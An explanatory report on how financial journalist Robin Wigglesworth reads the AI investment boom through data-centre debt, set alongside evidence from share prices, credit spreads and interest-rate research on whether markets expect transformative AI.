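# What Robin Wigglesworth's AI market coverage implies about expectations of transformative AI

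## How Wigglesworth reads the AI boom

Robin Wigglesworth is a financial journalist who edits Alphaville, the Financial Times (FT) blog for people who work in financial markets. The FT launched the blog in 2006, and Wigglesworth became its editor in 2022. He runs it from Oslo with three other writers, according to FIASI's *Robin Wigglesworth*, a profile from a society of bond analysts. He joined the FT from Bloomberg News in 2008 and has reported on the Gulf, capital markets, US markets and global finance. His book *Trillions* is about passive investing, in which funds buy every share in an index. *A Fabulous Debt*, published in September 2026, is a history of the bond market since medieval Venice. The publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *A Fabulous Debt* (2026), lists AI data centres among the things that bonds have paid for. He also hosts a podcast on financial history with his FT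 colleague Gillian Tett. Its premise is that "the same manias and mistakes resurface", according to Financial Times' *The Story of Money*.

Technology companies are now borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Wigglesworth reads the AI boom mainly through that borrowing. His coverage bears on whether investors expect transformative AI or only a large and profitable technology. Transformative AI would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by raising growth many times over. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related idea, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, though forecasters define it in different ways.

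### Shares, bonds and beliefs

A share is part ownership of a company. Its owner has a claim on the profit left after the company has paid everyone else, so a share's value has no upper limit. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. *The Latest Bond Thriller* (Weiser, 2026), a review of *A Fabulous Debt*, gives the conventional definition as publicly traded debt with a maturity of at least two years. The borrower promises to pay interest and return the sum lent, and normally owes nothing more.

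A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by buying it at today's price and holding it to maturity. Price and yield move in opposite directions. A bond that will pay $105 in one year yields 5% to someone who buys it for $100, and about 7% to someone who buys it for $98. When lenders grow nervous about a borrower, they pay less for its bonds, and the yield goes up.

Economists try to infer investors' beliefs from prices because investors put money behind their expectations. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 each in an ordinary future and $1,000 if its AI transformed the economy. Ignoring risk and the delay before the payoff, a price of $190 implies a 10% chance of the transformed future. But a 5% chance of the shares being worth $1,900 also gives a price of $190, so the price alone doesn't show how likely investors think the transformation is or how much they think the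 shares would then be worth.

Bonds are less useful for this purpose. The lender in the earlier example collects $105 whether the borrower's profits double or grow a hundredfold, so bond buyers care mostly about whether the borrower can repay. Most of Wigglesworth's evidence concerns bonds, so it is more useful for judging whether AI borrowers will repay than for judging how far AI will change the economy.

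### Why debt changed his mind

In an interview about the book, Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Everything flows from bonds*, Wigglesworth attributes the rise of bonds to their fixed interest, which makes the lender's income predictable, and to the lender's ability to sell the loan if he needs the money back. Both make people more willing to lend, which lowers the cost of borrowing. By the nineteenth century, Weiser notes, bonds had become the main way to finance canals and railways. Wigglesworth adds data centres to that list, qualified with a "maybe".

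Wigglesworth told Axios on 31 August 2026 that he "used to be profoundly relaxed" about whether AI was a bubble, meaning a period when prices stand well above what the assets' future profits will justify. He thinks bubbles are very hard to identify, and he regards large swings in share prices as normal for the stock market. *Why bonds are the most important market in the world* (Peck, 2026) reports that his view changed because the boom had "morphed" from a stock market mania into one fuelled by debt. Some of that debt is off the balance sheet, which means that separate entities owe it and it does not appear as borrowing in the technology company's own accounts.

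Debt issuance by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, jumped in 2025 after averaging just $28bn a year between 2021 and 2024, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*.

Debt matters so much because the damage from a default can spread. A fall in a company's share price makes its shareholders poorer but does not put the company in default. When a borrower misses a bond payment, its lenders take losses they had not planned for, and they may have to sell other assets or stop lending to other firms. Wigglesworth told Crisil Coalition Greenwich that the stock market can drop a lot without much economic damage, "but when the bond market breaks bad, we really notice it very quickly". The mortgage bonds behind the 2008 financial crisis are the obvious modern example. In September 2026 he told the political writer Sam Freedman that he had never belonged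 to "the tribe of debt scolds", but he also argued that tax breaks and regulation push companies and households to borrow more than they should, which leaves the world economy more fragile (Freedman 2026, *How much debt is too much?*).

Wigglesworth qualifies this worry. The big technology companies are very profitable, and he said in May on the FT's markets podcast, in Unhedged's *Are AI stocks the new railroad bonds?* (2026), that most of them would survive even if they lost every dollar they were putting into AI. He said this left him less worried than he would have been as a financial journalist in 1872. His argument is good for the hyperscalers but weaker for the smaller data-centre firms that have also borrowed to build and have no search engine or software business to fall back on.

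### The railway comparison

Wigglesworth's favourite parallel is the nineteenth-century American railway boom. He says the railways had issued $5bn to $6bn of bonds by 1890, which he scales to about $10tn in today's economy. He told Unhedged that the AI boom looks like "a tiny little gnat" by comparison.

The scaling takes the railway bonds as a share of American GDP and applies the same share to GDP now. The share given in the podcast conversation is a third, which implies a GDP of about $15bn in 1890 if the bonds totalled $5bn. American GDP is now roughly $30tn, and a third of that is $10tn. If the bonds totalled $6bn, the share would be 40% and the modern equivalent $12tn, so his round number is at the low end of his range.

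He has compared the $10tn with different figures. On the podcast he used a Morgan Stanley estimate that the hyperscalers would spend perhaps $1tn on data centres by 2027, and concluded that the railway boom was around ten times larger. This compares railway bonds with data-centre spending, much of which companies fund from profits. In the interview about his book he instead used "a few trillion dollars' worth of AI-related bonds", which cuts the ratio to perhaps three or four. That figure must include bonds that nobody has issued yet. JPMorgan forecasts that high-grade corporate debt will supply more than $2.1tn of data-centre finance over five years (Fortune, 2026).

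The larger difficulty is that American railways, which began borrowing in the 1830s, took decades to reach the 1890 total, while nearly all the AI debt belongs to the last two years or the next few. Spread evenly over thirty years, $10tn comes to about $330bn a year. JPMorgan expects the hyperscalers to issue $250bn in 2026, at home and abroad, and data-centre and chip companies outside the core high-grade market to raise about $170bn more. On this crude annual measure, AI borrowing already matches the railways' average pace.

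It would not match the railways' peak years, because their borrowing came in bursts. In July 2025, the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky estimated that AI data-centre spending, as a share of GDP, was about 20% of peak railway spending and still rising quickly (quoted in Willison 2025). That estimate is more than a year old, and AI spending has grown since. The railway boom was certainly bigger, but "ten times" overstates how much more intense it was than the present one.

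Bondholders lost out more than once, and the worst episode was the Panic of 1873, which Wigglesworth thinks arguably started with a crash in Austria. European investors lost heavily there and needed cash, so many of them (he lists Dutch burghers, German nobles and British merchants) sold their American railway bonds. The leading American bank Jay Cooke & Co, which had bet disastrously on the railroads, collapsed on 18 September. The Spectator's *The Panic of 1873 seems eerily familiar* puts the end of the depression that followed at 1896. People called it the Great Depression until that name passed to the depression of the 1930s. According to a historical interview by the journalist Derek Thompson, more crashes came in the early 1880s and the 1890s, and most of the busts began with the railways.

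Yet the railways worked. Wigglesworth calls them a miraculous technology that "literally made the United States" by turning a string of separate regions into one market. He draws a general lesson about manias from this, telling Unhedged that "the optimal level of bubbles and busts is not zero" because very big building projects only happen when people lose their senses for a while. Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a history of the 1873 crash, takes a similar position in *Around the World in One Long Depression* on Keen On, where he advises being optimistic about the AI boom "but don't buy the stock".

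This defence of manias depends on the boom leaving something useful behind. Railway lines lasted for generations, and the fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid before they went bust around 2000 still carries traffic. Data centres may not last as long. In the passage Willison quotes, Kedrosky objects that they are short-lived facilities whose hardware needs frequent replacement. Wigglesworth's answer on the podcast was that even if AI does not revolutionise the world, the new gas turbines and renewable energy will still be useful. He has also written about how AI data centres strain the grid, in a 2025 Alphaville piece cited in an essay from INET, the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Thousands of chips working in step can swing a site's demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. But power plants are only part of the spending, and a boom that left mainly power plants would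 provide less lasting value for the money than the railways did.

Wigglesworth has not reached a verdict on the AI boom. In May he suspected that people would "lose an ungodly amount of money at some point" but hoped that in twenty years it would look worthwhile for the world as a whole. He also left the question open in the interview about his book, saying, "Let's see where the ledger on data centers falls in future."

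### Alphaville and the SpaceX listing

Alphaville has been much blunter about SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite business. In February 2026 Musk combined it with his AI company xAI and the social network X in a deal valuing the combined company at $1.25tn, according to the Financial Times' *SpaceX IPO set to lock in Elon Musk's control*. SpaceX then prepared to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.75tn. Alphaville called this "the biggest bag holder operation in history". A bag holder is someone who still owns an asset after its price has collapsed. The quotation comes from a 5 March summary, TBPN Digest's *SpaceX eyes $1.75T IPO* (2026), which names no author. The article shows the outlook of the blog Wigglesworth edits, but four people write for Alphaville and he may not have written any of it.

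Alphaville wrote that buyers of SpaceX at the target valuation of $1.75tn had to make "comic book heroic assumptions" about growth. The target was almost 110 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $16bn. xAI was valued at $250bn, although in the first nine months of 2025 it had earned $210m in revenue and burned through $9.5bn in cash. AI Brief's *SpaceX's IPO filing turns xAI into a major investor concern* (2026) reports that the prospectus later gave 2025 revenue of more than $18bn and a loss of about $4.9bn, which does little to weaken Alphaville's argument.

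Investors still bought the shares, which went on sale on 12 June at $135 and closed that day at $160, making the company worth about $2.2tn (Fortune, 2026). Buyers who paid some 120 times revenue plainly expected extraordinary growth, but not necessarily from transformative AI. SpaceX was also selling them satellite internet, rockets, plans for Mars and data centres in orbit, and we can't tell from the share price how much value they placed on each. TBPN Digest adds that once a company this large joins the main stock indices, passive funds have to buy it whatever their managers think, so their purchases hold up the price without reflecting any belief about AI.

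### What he has said about AGI

Wigglesworth does not give a date for AGI in these remarks, or a probability that it will arrive. He is generally willing to give numbers. He told Peck that his worry about an American government default had gone from 1% to 3%, and immediately added that the figures were "completely made up and arbitrary".

The coverage comes closest to a view on transformative AI at the end of the May podcast, when the host asks what people in 2050 will remember about the present. The reply is that if AI turns out to be what some people say, "this year will be remembered as the foothills of AI", before the technology changed the economy completely. The Unhedged transcript does not label its speakers, but the remark directly follows a question to Wigglesworth and is probably his. It is conditional, and the speaker also names the Iran war as something the period may be known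 for. The speaker then drops the condition and says that, disaster or benefit, "we're at the foothills of it right now". It is fair to infer that he takes very large change seriously as a possibility, but not to infer a timeline.

He probably would not accept heavy spending by technology companies as proof that they are right about the future, either. UnHerd quotes him as saying that the metaverse, the virtual world Meta named itself after, has been "completely memory-holed by everyone", including Mark Zuckerberg. The Meta division responsible for it had lost $68.9bn by the end of 2024.

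Wigglesworth's worry about AI bonds doesn't imply that he expects transformative AI to be far off. Lenders can lose money even on a technology that succeeds if too many companies build at once and none can charge enough to cover its debts.

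## Whether valuations and spending show belief in transformative AI

The four biggest spenders on AI now put the equivalent of 2.44% of American GDP into long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. With GDP at roughly $30tn, that is about $730bn a year. The percentage comes from 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a survey of 914 AI companies published on a Chinese business site on 3 December. Some people see such spending as an ordinary investment boom with too much money in it, while others think nobody would spend so much without expecting AI to transform the economy.

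### Spending and borrowing in 2026

Bonds fund a growing share of the spending. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that Amazon has issued about $99bn of bonds this year, Alphabet about $80bn, and Meta and Oracle $25bn each, for a total of about $229bn. The companies have also raised money through separate entities off their balance sheets. Microsoft has issued no bonds. Brill manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt. 虎嗅网 puts AI-related bonds much higher, at more than $680bn, which must include other borrowers or earlier years.

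In November 2025 JPMorgan estimated that the build-out would cost $5tn, according to Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). The bank expected about $1.5tn to come over five years from investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Lending to riskier companies would add around $150bn. These two sources would cover about a third of the total, and the bank thought the build-out would also need every other capital market.

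### The case for an ordinary technology cycle

In a conventional cycle, a new technology earns good money, and several rivals each build as if they will win most of the market, so together they build too much. They spend their own cash first and borrow when it runs short, which is roughly where the hyperscalers are now. Brill expects their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, to fall to about minus $200bn in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029.

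Some past booms were bigger. In *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) put American investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. The shale oil boom of the 2010s was about as large, and the rise in IT investment during the dot-com years was twice as large. Japan's commercial property boom and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP. Investors in those booms didn't need to believe that offices or iron ore would transform the world economy. The 2.44% figure suggests that AI investment has since caught up with the dot-com boom, although it is a looser measure because it includes everything the four companies build anywhere in the world.

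Share prices may also reflect expectations of very large profits, without any belief in transformative AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3bn. Three weeks earlier, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated what a buyer at the reported $2tn valuation would earn over ten years if revenue grew as fast as it did in Alphabet's best decade. The buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year if Anthropic's revenue next year is about $193bn, but only 2.2% to 4.5%, less than a US government bond pays, if it is about $82bn. So a $2tn price requires one more year of extremely fast growth, followed by a decade of growth at a pace Alphabet has already achieved.

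### The case that only transformative AI justifies the bill

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, counts capital investment among the more useful inputs to AGI forecasts because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". A company can lose billions on data centres that sit idle, a risk its executives don't take by merely talking about AGI.

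Anthropic is the clearest case because it has no older business to rely on. Its prospectus lists about $900.9bn of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). About half falls due before the end of 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that some contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computing, while its customers can leave at any time.

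Anthropic's pitch to investors was in line with its commitments. In August it was preparing to tell them that its total addressable market was worth more than $30tn, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). That figure is the annual revenue it would collect if it won every possible customer, and it equals about a quarter of world GDP. AI could earn that much only by doing much of the world's paid work, which would be transformative. However, a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to give a high estimate of its market.

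The short life of AI hardware strengthens the argument. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, cites the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, who say that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as graphics chips. While railway investors could wait decades for traffic, chip buyers have to recover their costs within a few years, so they must expect heavy demand soon.

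How heavy? The Financial Times has estimated that Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $602bn to earn a 20% return on its commitments. EconoTimes, which takes the calculation from the Indian newspaper Mint, names no FT author, and there is no reason to credit it to Wigglesworth. The method treats the commitments as roughly $1tn of invested capital:

- A 20% return on $1tn is $200bn a year after tax.
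- At a tax rate of 17%, Anthropic needs about $241bn of operating profit to keep $200bn.
- If 40% of revenue becomes operating profit, $241bn of profit takes about $602bn of revenue.

The estimate is harsh because Anthropic does not pay the full $1tn today. It will pay for much of the computing in the 2030s and some as late as 2045. A required return of 10% would halve the revenue needed to about $301bn.

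But even $602bn of annual revenue does not require transformative AI. It is 0.5% of world GDP and 2% of the market in Anthropic's pitch. Walmart already has higher annual revenue, though at a far thinner margin. Applying the FT's method to JPMorgan's $5tn gives about $3tn of revenue, or 2.5% of world GDP. That would be one of the largest industries in history, but it would not by itself multiply the economy's growth rate.

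Companies also spend for fear of falling behind. Suppose a search company is worth $3tn, and its managers see a 20% chance that a rival's AI will take half the business. The expected loss is $300bn, so spending $200bn to remove the danger makes sense even if AI never adds to the company's profits. If its rivals reason the same way, the industry as a whole could spend more than the technology will ever earn. This explanation is more plausible because, as Wigglesworth observes, most of the big companies could survive losing their whole AI investment.

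Fear explains less of the spending at Anthropic, whose only business is AI, and growth may explain more. The company generally buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so with revenue multiplying each year, it has to order far more than it can use today. The spending is good evidence that executives expect enormous demand for AI, but weak evidence that they expect a new industrial revolution.

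### Revenue growth

That demand is real so far and is the best evidence against a bubble. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its recent sales annualized, was about $1bn at the end of 2024 and nearly $10bn a year later. It reached $30bn in March 2026 and $47bn in May, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO：人工智能公司需“数千亿美元”收入 否则将面临生存风险* (2026), a Chinese news report. By the end of October it was about $81bn, EconoTimes reports. Actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn, against $2.5bn in the same period of 2025.

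Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than quadrupled in the first five months of 2026, but growth slowed to about 70% over the next five. Even at the slower pace, if it held, revenue would pass $602bn in about a year and a half. Very few companies grow that fast at that size, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies need hundreds of billions of dollars of annual revenue to survive.

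In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) read the prospectus and still thought the AI boom looked like a bubble. They accept that the growth is impressive but argue that Anthropic's spending commitments will make a $2tn valuation very hard to justify. The third-quarter operating loss of $567m gives their argument some support, although Anthropic's preferred adjusted measure shows a profit of $2.5bn.

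Revenue elsewhere in the industry is harder to interpret because some of it is money the industry itself invested. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $25bn in Anthropic, and Anthropic has secured a large supply of computing from Amazon. This arrangement makes the cloud companies' sales look stronger than they otherwise would, but it affects Anthropic's sales less because they come from the people and businesses that use its models.

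### Why a share price cannot settle the matter

As with the $190 share earlier, one price can fit very different beliefs. Let *p* be the chance of transformative AI. Again ignoring risk and delay:

value today = (1 − *p*) × value in an ordinary future + *p* × value under transformative AI

Investors reveal only the left-hand side when they trade, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. All the investors in this table would value the company at $1.9tn:

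| Chance of transformative AI | Value in an ordinary future | Value under transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1tn | $10tn |
| 0% | $1.9tn | does not matter |
| 30% | $1tn | $4tn |
| 50% | $1tn | $2.8tn |

The investors in the second row give transformative AI no chance and expect higher ordinary profits. Those in the last row think it is as likely as not, but they expect shareholders to keep little of the gain. Rivals might compete prices down to cost, or governments might tax the profits heavily. EconoFact, a website on economic policy, describes a milder version of this as a "profitability bust", in which a technology brings economic gains but company profits are too small to pay for what investors built.

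A fall in the price is just as ambiguous. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks this autumn, according to 虎嗅网. The same fall would take the company in the table from $1.9tn to about $1.03tn. Investors in the first row might have cut their estimate of the probability of transformative AI from 10% to almost nothing, or those in the second row might have decided that competition would reduce ordinary profits.

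### What credit spreads measure

Corporate bonds provide even less information about the upside, because lenders don't share in it. The credit spread, the extra yield a company pays over government debt, therefore mainly measures how much lenders fear default.

At the end of November, Brill put the average spread on investment-grade corporate bonds in the high 70s of basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If lenders saw a 10% chance that transformative AI would make a borrower perfectly safe, a spread of 78 basis points would fall to about 70. Spreads move for many other reasons, so bond traders could easily miss such a small change. Transformative AI could also push spreads up if lenders feared that a rival would develop it first and leave the borrower with obsolete data centres.

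In 2026 lenders became more selective but did not panic. American companies issued $1.9tn of bonds in the first eight months, almost 30% more than a year earlier, and Brill sees no effect on spreads in the broader market. That market includes every kind of business, however, so its average spread can hide trouble among AI borrowers. Oracle's spreads widened as its financing needs began to worry investors. Lenders have also asked for faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and they prefer finished data centres to half-built ones. Brill is holding back money because he expects AI debt to fall in price.

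Smaller AI borrowers often use private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks. Aldasoro and his colleagues found in January that such loans to AI companies carried an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other borrowers. Share prices, by contrast, imply unusually large returns, so they conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

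Stock and bond investors could also both be right. A company with a 10% chance of becoming ten times as valuable, and an ordinary risk of default otherwise, should have a high share price and an ordinary credit spread.

### Warnings in the press

Whether AI shares are overpriced is a separate question from whether the technology is transformative. Economists at Cambridge and London Business School have tried to answer the first question using 170 years of financial journalism. According to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026), they used a language model to select the roughly 468,000 articles that discussed financial markets in substance, out of about 796,000 from *The Economist*, and to score each for signs of speculation. They then compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

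One method in the study gave a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, and 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. Two other methods put the 2026 probability at only about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). The models had only 22 bubbles to learn from, so the estimate depends heavily on which model is used. The archive runs only from 1843 to 2013, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), so the 2026 estimate must rest on newer text.

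The economists also found that the press warns too often. Historically, journalists' coverage implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7% of the time, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The index allows for this by measuring whether the press is more worried than usual, which it plainly is now. 虎嗅网 counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. In November, Wigglesworth's FT colleague, the columnist Katie Martin, wrote in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* (2026) that any reasonable person could see the hallmarks of an unsustainable party.

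None of the study's percentages is the probability of an imminent crash, but London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), tells business leaders to prepare for one. The fall in technology shares since September fits the warning, but a single fall cannot show whether 97% or 40% was the better estimate. The study is also not evidence against the technology, which the researchers regard as highly productive.

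### Four combinations of price and technology

AI companies could be fairly valued even if AI is a useful but ordinary technology. According to Brill, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365bn since the end of 2024, and their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by $323bn. Companies whose earnings grow that fast can carry a lot of debt. But this measure of earnings makes their finances look stronger than they are, because it excludes depreciation and chips wear out quickly.

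AI could also be ordinary and overpriced. Suppose the models level off as good office software, and customers move to whichever is cheapest. Anthropic would still owe for its computing, and the hyperscalers would own data centres that nobody needed. In January, the investment firm GMO (2026) expected something like this, with profits plunging and the economy suffering a major setback, although it did not yet see the usual signs of a market peak. Aldasoro and his colleagues found that when earlier investment booms ended, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average.

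If AI is transformative and shareholders keep a good part of the gain, today's prices could be fair or even too low. A company that trades at $1.9tn because investors see a 10% chance that it will be worth $10tn would prove very cheap if it reached that value. Anthropic's growth makes this somewhat plausible, as Anthropic would need only 2% of the market it describes to reach the FT's $602bn.

Finally, AI could transform the economy and still ruin many of its investors. The internet is a precedent, although it did not multiply economic growth. Weldon recalls in *Is the AI bubble about to go pop* that the Nasdaq index of technology shares fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015, so people who bought at the top waited fifteen years to recover their money even though they were right about the internet. Wigglesworth comes closest to this view, since he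 suspects that investors will lose a fortune on something the world is later glad to have, though a technology can be well worth having without being transformative.

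## What interest rates say about transformative AI

Share prices and credit spreads reflect beliefs about both AI and which companies will profit from it. A US government bond pays the same whichever companies profit, so its yield depends more on what investors expect for the economy as a whole. Wigglesworth watches bonds mainly for signs that borrowers are in trouble, but economists have also studied them for signs that investors expect transformative AI.

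### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates would already be high if investors expected AGI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years gains little by saving $100 until then, and would rather spend it now or even borrow. If most people feel this way, fewer of them lend, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The same happens if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they don't expect to live to use their savings. Expecting either outcome should therefore raise the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

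Economists write the relationship as:

r = ρ + γg + δ

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the yearly return people need before they will wait for their money, even if they expect to be no richer later.
- *γ* is aversion to uneven consumption, or how strongly people prefer steady spending to lean years followed by rich ones. At a value of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.
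- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, which in the long run roughly follows the growth of the economy.
- *δ* is the annual risk of extinction.

If impatience is 1%, aversion is 1 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Chow and his colleagues define transformative AI that goes well by growth of 30%, which gives a real rate of 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point to either rate.

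*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) tests the link between growth and interest rates. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-protected bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. An analysis using inflation forecasts from 89 countries showed a similar pattern. None of these countries grew at anything like 30%, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

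The June 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) again finds that real rates rise with growth expectations. It also notes that the formula leaves out precautionary saving. If AI makes the future harder to predict, people may save more, which lowers interest rates.

### How a 30-year bond would react

Suppose a bond pays $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, and nothing before then. The calculation below uses the same 1% impatience and aversion of 1, and compounds continuously so that the yearly rates can be added together.

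1. If growth stays at 2%, the rate is 3% a year for thirty years, or 90% in total. The bond is worth $100 × e^(−0.9), or $40.66 today, and yields 3%.
2. If growth is certain to jump to 30% after year 10, investors face ten years at 3% and twenty at 31%. The total is 650%, which averages about 21.7% a year. The bond is worth only 15 cents.
3. If the jump has a 20% chance, investors average the two prices: 0.8 × $40.66 + 0.2 × $0.15 = $32.56. A bond that costs $32.56 and pays $100 in thirty years yields only about 3.7%.

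| Chance of the jump | Price today | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

After the jump, people would end up almost 500 times as rich as today, so the bond's $100 would be worth almost nothing to them. A 20% chance of that future lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which adds only about 0.74 percentage points to the yield over thirty years. A 20% chance of extinction before the bond pays out would have almost the same effect. Averaging the yields instead would give 6.7% for a 20% chance, which is too high because investors pay the average of the possible prices, and a bond can't lose more than its whole value.

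Ordinary yield movements are large enough to hide this effect. The yield on the 30-year Treasury, the US government's longest bond, ranged from 4.63% to 5.66% in the year to late November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). That range is wider than the whole effect of a 20% chance. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) reports that the yield rose by 0.22 points in one week of November. In the example, a rise of that size would mean the chance of the jump had gone from 20% to 25%.

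Chow and his colleagues argued that low real rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly wrong. Their argument is strong evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI, because near-certainty would produce a real yield of 20%, which nobody could miss. It is much weaker evidence against investors seeing a sizeable chance, but less than 50%, of transformative AI.

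### Saving for a share of AI

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition for wealth to the basic argument. In its model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Richer households control more of it, so every household has a reason to save heavily beforehand, even though they all save equally and none gains a larger share.

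Interest rates rise in this model, even though more saving normally lowers them. Households get a share of AI only by owning capital, such as a stake in a business, so a bond has to pay a much higher return before anyone will hold it. Maresca calculated the rates using two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus. He assumed that productivity would grow by 30% a year afterwards.

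| Forecast | How households share AI | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

With equal shares, the result follows the argument of Chow and his colleagues, leaving out extinction. Competition for wealth roughly doubles the 30-year rate. It raises the one-year rate even more because AI might arrive next year, before households have saved enough.

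These are not realistic forecasts of interest rates. Households in the model start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on bonds earning their holders no share of AI. If bonds earned a share too, they would not need to pay extra, and the rush to save would push rates down.

Maresca has since built a model with the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Other people, whose wages may fall, have more reason to save in safe bonds. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, so in this model low yields are weak evidence either way about whether investors expect transformative AI.

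New products also complicate the basic formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring entirely new goods, not just more of the same ones. If AI invented a treatment that added decades of life, people might value money after the invention more than money today, even though they would be far richer. A respondent in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the inference but expects that most investors would still value extra money less once they were rich. That seems right for growth of 30% a year, since few people could find enough new treatments to spend 500 times their current income on.

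### What yields do when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi look at changes in interest rates, which avoids having to decide what a normal rate is. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured how US government yields moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. It generally began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Inflation-protected yields fell too. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, found falls of more than 0.12 points around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. Doubling the sample has not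 changed the direction of the result.

To test whether chance could explain the falls, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, after correcting for the many maturities they tested, results this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Over the longer window the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

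They also split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier, as it did around 17 releases, or later, as it did around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and showed no reliable change around the rest.

This is the opposite of what the formula implies. Faster AI progress should mean higher growth or a higher risk of extinction, and either should raise yields. If the formula holds and the aversion is 2, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to almost 1.5 points, which is most of America's normal growth. Investors are unlikely to expect such a large fall. Andrews and Farboodi also find the estimates surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

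Maresca's second model is one of them. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they put much of the gain into safe bonds. AI could also make the government's debt safer by raising tax revenue, but the cost of insuring against an American default barely moved around the releases.

*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the bond investment firm PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall to the term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO expects AI to increase demand for safe assets for some years, even if it eventually raises growth.

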